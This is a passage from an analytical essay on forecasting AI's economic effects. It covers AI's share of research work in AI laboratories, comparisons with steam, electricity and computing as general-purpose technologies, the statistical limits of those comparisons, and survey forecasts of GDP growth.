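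Records of how scientists use chatbots also suggest that AI mostly helps with the easier parts of research. In *Science at the Frontier*, Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026) analysed more than half a million messages from 1,819 academic scientists who use ChatGPT. Reading and writing accounted for over half of the average scientist's use, and scientists sent follow-ups to clarify, check or revise the answer after about a third of their requests. Anthropic's *How scientists use Claude* (2026) found something similar in 207,000 research sessions. According to Business Science Daily's *AI for Scientific Discovery* (2026), scientists used Claude most where it already performed well, and less on the problems they considered hardest.

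Of the ChatGPT users who answered a survey, 98% expected AI to speed up discovery in their field. They had signed up for a plan for academic researchers, so they were probably keener on AI than most. All three studies also come from companies that sell AI, though their findings about bottlenecks do little to promote it.

AI research may be less affected by these problems than biology or chemistry. An AI agent that changes code can run it and see the result at once, while a biologist may wait weeks for cells to grow. Evidence from biology and chemistry labs is therefore a poor guide to whether AI can speed up its own development, though it is a good guide to how quickly the benefits would reach medicine.

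### AI's share of the work in AI laboratories

AI already does much of the work at the companies that build it. Chan and colleagues report that AI's share of approved code at Anthropic rose from a few per cent in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026. The share of research and development that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. An OpenAI chart reproduced by Willison (2026) shows that the median researcher's daily spending on AI there rose from almost nothing in February to about $600 by late August.

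These figures measure how much companies use AI, which can rise much faster than the pace of discovery. *RSI Is the New AGI* describes an eightfold rise in the amount of code each Anthropic employee produced, but this does not imply that the company's models were improving eight times as fast. Some of the code may be of little value, and Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* distinguishes engineering, such as writing code and setting up computers, from the research that guides it.

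Estimates differ on how much a given gain in employees' productivity would speed up AI progress. Anthropic put the gain from its Mythos Preview model at about fourfold, and estimated that doubling the pace of progress would take a gain roughly ten times larger. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* questions both claims. It estimates that making employees' work about five times faster would be enough to double the pace, so a real fourfold gain would already have had a dramatic effect.

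Anthropic and Redwood Research differ about how much labour matters compared with chips. If labour has a weight of one third, as in Ho and Whitfill's calculation, a fourfold gain makes progress about 1.6 times as fast (the cube root of 4), and an eightfold gain doubles its speed. Anthropic's estimate implies a weight of less than one fifth, while Redwood Research's implies more than two fifths.

A more direct test is whether AI models are improving faster. They are, but this may have little to do with AI doing research. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* uses an index that combines many tests, and finds that the best score began to rise almost twice as fast in April 2024. The speedup came well before AI wrote most of the laboratories' code, and at roughly the time that models that reason at length before answering arrived.

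A further jump in early 2026 fits the timing better. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* reports Anthropic's own estimates of how much the trend on this index steepened. Progress became 1.86 times as fast if the break came with the model Claude Opus 4.5, or 4.28 times as fast if it came with the next version, Opus 4.6. Because the estimate more than doubles when the starting point moves by one model, it depends too much on a single strong release, Mythos Preview, to establish a new trend.

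Chan and colleagues conclude that productivity gains from automating AI research had not reached the level needed for an explosion by September 2026, but that newer systems were probably getting close. The rise in AI's share of AI research is better evidence that they were getting close than any measurement of AI's effect on progress.

### Faster AI progress and faster economic growth

Explosive progress in AI software would not automatically produce explosive GDP growth. A laboratory could make its models a hundred times more efficient while hospitals, builders and farms carried on as before. Ho and Whitfill suggest that companies might use their best AI for AI research before selling it widely, in which case progress could speed up sharply before most of the world noticed.

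The size of AI's economic effect depends on whether better AI also speeds up research elsewhere. Jones and Tonetti estimate that free and unlimited software would raise GDP by less than 1%, but they hold other technology fixed. Davidson and colleagues let better software speed up research in other sectors, which explains much of the difference between the two results.

If AI could do all kinds of research, growth could be very fast even with low returns. Suppose the number of AI researchers doubled every year and they could carry out every experiment themselves. With returns of 0.32, the economy's productivity would eventually grow by about 25% a year, close to the threshold for explosive growth.

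The result changes if people still have to do a tenth of research tasks, such as running clinical trials or building test equipment. With an elasticity of 0.5, research effort could then rise at most 100-fold, and productivity would end up about 4.4 times as high as otherwise. Spread over thirty years, that gain would add about 5 percentage points to annual growth, far more than the 1 to 1.5 points of past booms. Growth would still slow again once the gain was complete, as it did after electricity and computing.

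## How much weight a few past technologies can bear

Nobody yet knows how much human labour AI will replace or how much it will speed up research, so a forecaster might start with the economic effects of steam, electricity and computing and adjust from there. But economists disagree about which technologies belong in the comparison, and even the cases they agree on are few, related to one another and chosen with hindsight.

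### Which technologies to count

Lipsey, Carlaw and Bekar's book *Economic Transformations* (2005) lists 24 general-purpose technologies. The list begins with the domestication of plants and includes writing, bronze, the three-masted sailing ship and the printing press. Fourteen of the 24 date from the late eighteenth century or later. Some are ways of organising work, such as the factory system and mass production.

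The longer list also splits steam, one of the usual three cases, into the steam engine, the railway and the iron steamship. Crafts's peak of 0.41 percentage points a year for steam combines all three, none of which contributed more than 0.26 points by itself. A forecaster who averaged past contributions would therefore expect less from AI simply because steam was counted as three technologies instead of one.

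Bekar, Carlaw and Lipsey, in *General Purpose Technologies in Theory, Application and Controversy*, list six characteristics of a general-purpose technology. It starts out crude and develops alongside a group of supporting technologies, as computers do with chips. It makes many other inventions possible, and some of these transform the economy and often politics or society too. It has no close substitutes and has applications across much of the economy, although it may serve only one purpose, as railways do.

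The economic historian Alexander Field doubts that general-purpose technologies form a useful category. Bekar and colleagues quote two of his examples, the cotton gin, which had a single purpose but arguably a large effect on productivity, and the felt-tipped pen, which has many uses but was only a small improvement on earlier pens. They reply that the pen does not qualify because it has many close substitutes, and that their theory allows inventions outside the category to matter just as much. They concede that the category's boundary is blurred, but point out that economists find it useful to distinguish monopolies from competitive industries despite the many cases in between.

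Bekar and colleagues define general-purpose technologies by how they work rather than by their effect on growth. They argue that such a technology can sustain growth without causing a slowdown or a surge. This makes the concept easier to defend but less useful for forecasting. If they are right, showing that AI is a general-purpose technology would not show how large its effect will be or when it will come.

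Jovanovic and Rousseau instead describe a general-purpose technology as one "important enough to have a protracted aggregate impact". By that definition, every general-purpose technology has a large effect, but nobody can be sure that AI is one until the effect has arrived.

Technologies that meet the same definition can also spread differently because their benefits differ. Agrawal and colleagues point out that steam provided power and the internet made communication cheaper, whereas they see AI as making prediction cheaper. They cite a study of 86,879 American workplaces in 2000, which found that workplaces in large cities were more likely to use advanced internet software that needed specialists to install. Those in smaller places were slightly more likely to use email and the web, probably because they gained more from easier communication with the outside world.

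### Tests of whether AI belongs

Economists usually identify general-purpose technologies with at least a decade of hindsight, for example by counting how often later patents cite the early ones. Goldfarb, Taska and Teodoridis (2022) looked for earlier signs in job advertisements in *Could Machine Learning be a General Purpose Technology?* They compared 21 emerging technologies, including blockchain, 3D printing and quantum computing, using adverts posted on more than 40,000 online job boards between 2010 and 2019.

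They measured how evenly the job adverts requiring each technology were spread across industries, as a sign of widespread use. They counted how many of those adverts were for research jobs and calculated their share of the total, as signs that the technology was still improving. They also measured how evenly the research jobs were spread across industries, as a sign that users were inventing things with the technology.

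Machine learning and related technologies, such as data science and language processing, ranked at or near the top on all of these measures. As a group, they looked more like a general-purpose technology in 2019 than telecommunications did, which other researchers had already put in the class. But Goldfarb and colleagues could only rank the candidates, because no one has established how high a technology must score to qualify. Quantum computing may also have scored poorly only because it was too new.

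Vannuccini and Prytkova reached the opposite conclusion in *Artificial Intelligence's New Clothes?* (2021). They found that AI had many uses but that few firms relied on it. In an American survey covering 2017, fewer than 3% of firms were using or testing any given AI technology on the list. They also argued that AI had close substitutes, since most firms could go back to older software or to people. They preferred to call AI a "large technical system", a kind of infrastructure like the internet, whose algorithms, chips and data have to improve together.

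The adoption figures are out of date, because about a fifth of American firms were using AI by May 2026. The argument about substitutes would also have excluded the electric motor in 1900, when most factories could still have gone back to steam. Electricity also needed a system of power stations, wires and motors, so being a system does not set AI apart from it.

Vannuccini and Prytkova think AI is delayed mainly by its suppliers, who have to obtain data, hardware and skilled staff, whereas earlier technologies had to wait for their users to reorganise. If so, the forty years electricity took would be a poor guide to AI. But evidence since 2021 points more to users, because many firms have access to capable models and still use them for only a few tasks.

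### Too few cases, and related ones

Suppose that AI belongs with steam, electricity and computing, and that there is no advance reason to expect its effect to be larger or smaller than theirs. AI then has a one in four chance of having the largest effect of the four, and a one in four chance of having the smallest. Even on this favourable assumption, its peak contribution is as likely to fall outside the historical range of 0.41 to 1.79 points as inside it. For a railway planner with 60 comparable projects, the chance that a new project would fall outside their range is only about 3%.

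Three cases are also weak evidence against an unusual outcome. None of the three technologies caused explosive growth, but if each had an independent 30% chance of causing it, there would still be about a one-in-three chance that none did (0.7³ = 0.34).

Twenty-four independent failures would be much stronger evidence, because at the same odds they would happen only about one time in 5,000. But the technologies on the longer list are not independent. Electricity made the electronic computer possible, and the computer made the internet possible. The list counts electricity, the internal combustion engine, the car and mass production as four technologies, but all four were spreading during the same surge in American productivity in the 1920s.

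Statisticians have a formula for how much information related cases provide about an average:

effective number of cases = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

Here n is the number of cases and ρ is the correlation between them, which is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if they always move together. If ρ were 0.5, a value chosen for illustration, three cases would provide as much evidence as 1.5 independent ones, and 24 cases only as much as 1.9. Adding more technologies therefore adds very little evidence if they developed in the same few economies and depended on one another.

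### Cases chosen because they succeeded

Economic historians study steam, electricity and computing because these technologies changed the economy. A forecaster in 2026 doesn't yet know how important AI will be, so the right comparison is with every technology that looked as promising at a similar stage, including the disappointments. Bekar and colleagues give the example of hydrogen fuel cells, which have many characteristics of a general-purpose technology but have never become efficient enough to spread widely.

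Suppose, using invented numbers, that ten technologies once looked as promising as AI does now, and that three went on to raise annual growth by 1 percentage point and the other seven by 0.1 points. The average for all ten is 0.37 points, so a forecast based only on the three successes would be nearly three times too high.

Hindsight can also make the delays look too short, because the average covers only technologies that have already produced a surge in productivity. Lipsey, Carlaw and Bekar include nanotechnology in their list of general-purpose technologies, but it has not produced a visible surge, so its delay cannot be counted yet.

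Selection could also bias a forecast downwards. Some economists put farming and the Industrial Revolution in a separate class from electricity because their effects were so large. If every technology with an enormous effect goes into the other class, a forecast based on the remaining cases will never predict an enormous effect. So it is unclear whether hindsight makes forecasts of AI's effect too high or too low.

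### How the starting date changes the forecast

Forecasters' common estimate that electricity took 40 years to raise productivity depends on when they start counting. History News Network's *It took decades for the economic impact of electricity to become clear* dates the first generating stations in New York and London to 1881, roughly 40 years before the productivity surge that began around 1919. Jovanovic and Rousseau start the electric era in 1894, which makes the delay 25 years. Counting from Faraday's experiments of 1831 makes it almost 90.

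AI also has several plausible starting dates. Researchers adopted the name "artificial intelligence" for a workshop at Dartmouth College in 1956. In 2012 a neural network called AlexNet won an image-recognition contest by a wide margin, which persuaded many researchers to take up the methods behind today's AI. OpenAI released ChatGPT in 2022. The table shows when AI's main effect would arrive for each combination of starting date and delay.

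| Start of AI | 25-year delay | 40-year delay | 90-year delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dartmouth workshop, 1956 | 1981 | 1996 | 2046 |
| AlexNet, 2012 | 2037 | 2052 | 2102 |
| ChatGPT, 2022 | 2047 | 2062 | 2112 |

A forty-year delay would put AI's effect in 1996, 2052 or 2062, depending on whether the count starts in 1956, 2012 or 2022. The 1996 forecast would have been wrong, since there was no AI boom that year, but someone who still believed in the delay could move the starting date to 2012 or 2022. As long as the starting date can change after a forecast fails, the claim that AI will follow the historical delay is almost impossible to disprove.

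Matching similar events in the histories of electricity and AI helps, but even careful matching leaves a range of about 25 years. Faraday's experiments are most like the early AI research of the 1950s, which points to the mid-2040s. The first generating stations are most like ChatGPT, since both brought the technology to paying customers, and this points to the early 2060s. Jovanovic and Rousseau's starting date, just before the Niagara Falls power station began supplying electricity in 1895, is perhaps most like 2012, because in both cases an existing technology became good enough to spread much more widely. That points to 2037.

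A technology rarely becomes general-purpose in a single year. Bekar and colleagues say that the electronic computer clearly was not a general-purpose technology in 1950 and clearly was one by 1990, but that economists can argue about when it became one. The estimated impact of a technology also depends on when the measured period ends. In an early comparison, Crafts measured steam's contribution only up to 1860, but later estimates covering a longer period put its peak in 1850–70.

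### A small chance of explosive growth

A forecaster who trusts the comparison with past technologies may still think there is some chance that AI is different. That chance can have very different effects on the median forecast, which is equally likely to be too high or too low, and on the average, which weights each outcome by its probability.

Suppose growth would be 2% a year without AI. A forecaster thinks AI will probably add about 1 percentage point, as past technologies did, and describes the uncertainty with a normal distribution that has a standard deviation of 0.5 points. The forecaster also allows a small chance that growth will instead reach 30%. The table shows how the overall forecast changes with that chance.

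| Chance of 30% growth | Median growth forecast | Average growth forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 3.00% | 3.0% |
| 2% | 3.01% | 3.5% |
| 5% | 3.03% | 4.4% |
| 10% | 3.07% | 5.7% |
| 20% | 3.16% | 8.4% |

With a 10% chance of explosive growth, the average is 0.9 × 3% + 0.1 × 30% = 5.7%, nearly twice what it would be without that chance. The median rises by less than a tenth of a point, because most of the probability is still on ordinary growth.

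The effect on the size of the economy is larger, because growth compounds. After ten years, output would be about 1.34 times its starting level at 3% growth and nearly 14 times at 30%. A 10% chance of 30% growth raises the average to about 2.6 times its starting level.

Two forecasters could both expect average growth of about 3% and still disagree about whether AI might transform the economy. Past technologies can help them forecast growth in the case where it doesn't become explosive. They are little help in choosing between a 2% and a 10% chance of explosive growth, because three past technologies without explosive growth would be likely at either probability. That choice depends mostly on whether AI can replace labour and automate research. The average forecast also depends heavily on this probability, which nobody can estimate well, so a high average is no more reliable than that estimate.

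### What forecasters expected in early 2026

The survey by Karger and colleagues shows how economists and others weigh these possibilities. It ran from October 2025 to February 2026 and covered 69 economists, 52 AI experts from industry and policy organisations, 38 "superforecasters" with a record of unusually accurate predictions, and 401 members of the public. The organisers paid the respondents, who took about eight hours on average to complete it.

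The respondents forecast American economic growth, overall and under three scenarios for AI's abilities in 2030. In the "rapid" scenario, AI is better than people at most mental and physical tasks. The table gives the average probability that each group assigned to that scenario and each group's median forecasts of annual GDP growth.

| Group | Chance of rapid progress | Growth, 2025–29 | Growth, 2045–49 | Growth if progress is rapid, 2025–29 | Growth if progress is rapid, 2045–49 |
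|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 14% | 2.5% | 2.5% | 3.3% | 3.5% |
| AI experts | 16% | 2.5% | 3.0% | 3.7% | 5.3% |
| Superforecasters | 13% | 2.5% | 2.5% | 3.7% | 4.0% |
| Public | 18% | 2.4% | 2.8% | 3.5% | 4.5% |

The economists expected AI to improve a great deal, giving a 61% chance to moderate or rapid progress. Yet they expected growth of only 2.5%, slightly above most official and private forecasts. Even in the rapid scenario, no group's median growth forecast came close to 30%.

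Past technologies were an important reason for this caution. According to Karger and colleagues, economists often pointed out that electrification, cars and personal computers had taken decades to raise productivity. Some doubted that a developed economy could sustain double-digit growth because none ever had. The superforecasters relied most on past growth rates. But many of the economists' other reasons, such as an ageing population, lower immigration, trade wars, and the time needed to build power plants and data centres, had little to do with earlier technologies.

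The economists' productivity forecasts are closer to the record of past technologies than their GDP forecasts are. They expected labour productivity growth to rise from 1.9% in 2025 to 2.5% in 2050. That rise of about 0.6 points is smaller than the 1 to 1.5 points Syverson attributes to past booms. In the rapid scenario, where AI outperforms people at most tasks, they expected growth of 3.2% in 2030 and 4.0% in 2050. The rise of about 1.3 points by 2030 would match a past boom, and the rise of about 2.1 points by 2050 would exceed the top of Syverson's range by more than half a point. The economists therefore expected even AI this capable to raise productivity growth only somewhat more than electricity or computing did.

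Karger and colleagues suggest that respondents may have relied too heavily on the past because the survey displayed historical data prominently beside the questions. A reader who commented on their online summary thought instead that economists were imagining AI as an aid to existing work and overlooking new kinds of operation, such as warehouses designed entirely for robots. Neither the comment nor task-based forecasts estimate how much such operations would add to growth.

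The sample is another reason for caution, because only about 3% of the 4,866 experts invited completed the survey. The economists who took part were younger and more often European than those invited, although adjusting for experience and location made little difference to the results. Respondents may also have interpreted the scenarios in different ways. AI has advanced considerably since the survey closed in February 2026.

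However, newer answers might not change the growth forecasts much. A separate panel answered a shorter version of the survey in February and early March 2026. Its median economist put the chance of rapid progress at 20%, compared with 10% in the main survey, but the panel's economists still expected growth of 2.5% in 2030.

The survey is least informative about explosive growth. Respondents gave a central forecast, a figure that growth had a 10% chance of falling below, and a figure it had a 10% chance of exceeding. Someone who saw a 5% chance of explosive growth could give nearly the same three figures as someone who thought it impossible. When Karger and colleagues combined the answers into one distribution, they also capped growth at 10% so that a few extreme forecasts would not dominate their measure of disagreement. The medians are therefore consistent with a wide range of views about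 explosive growth. About a quarter of the AI experts gave a central forecast of 10% or more for the late 2040s if AI progress was rapid.
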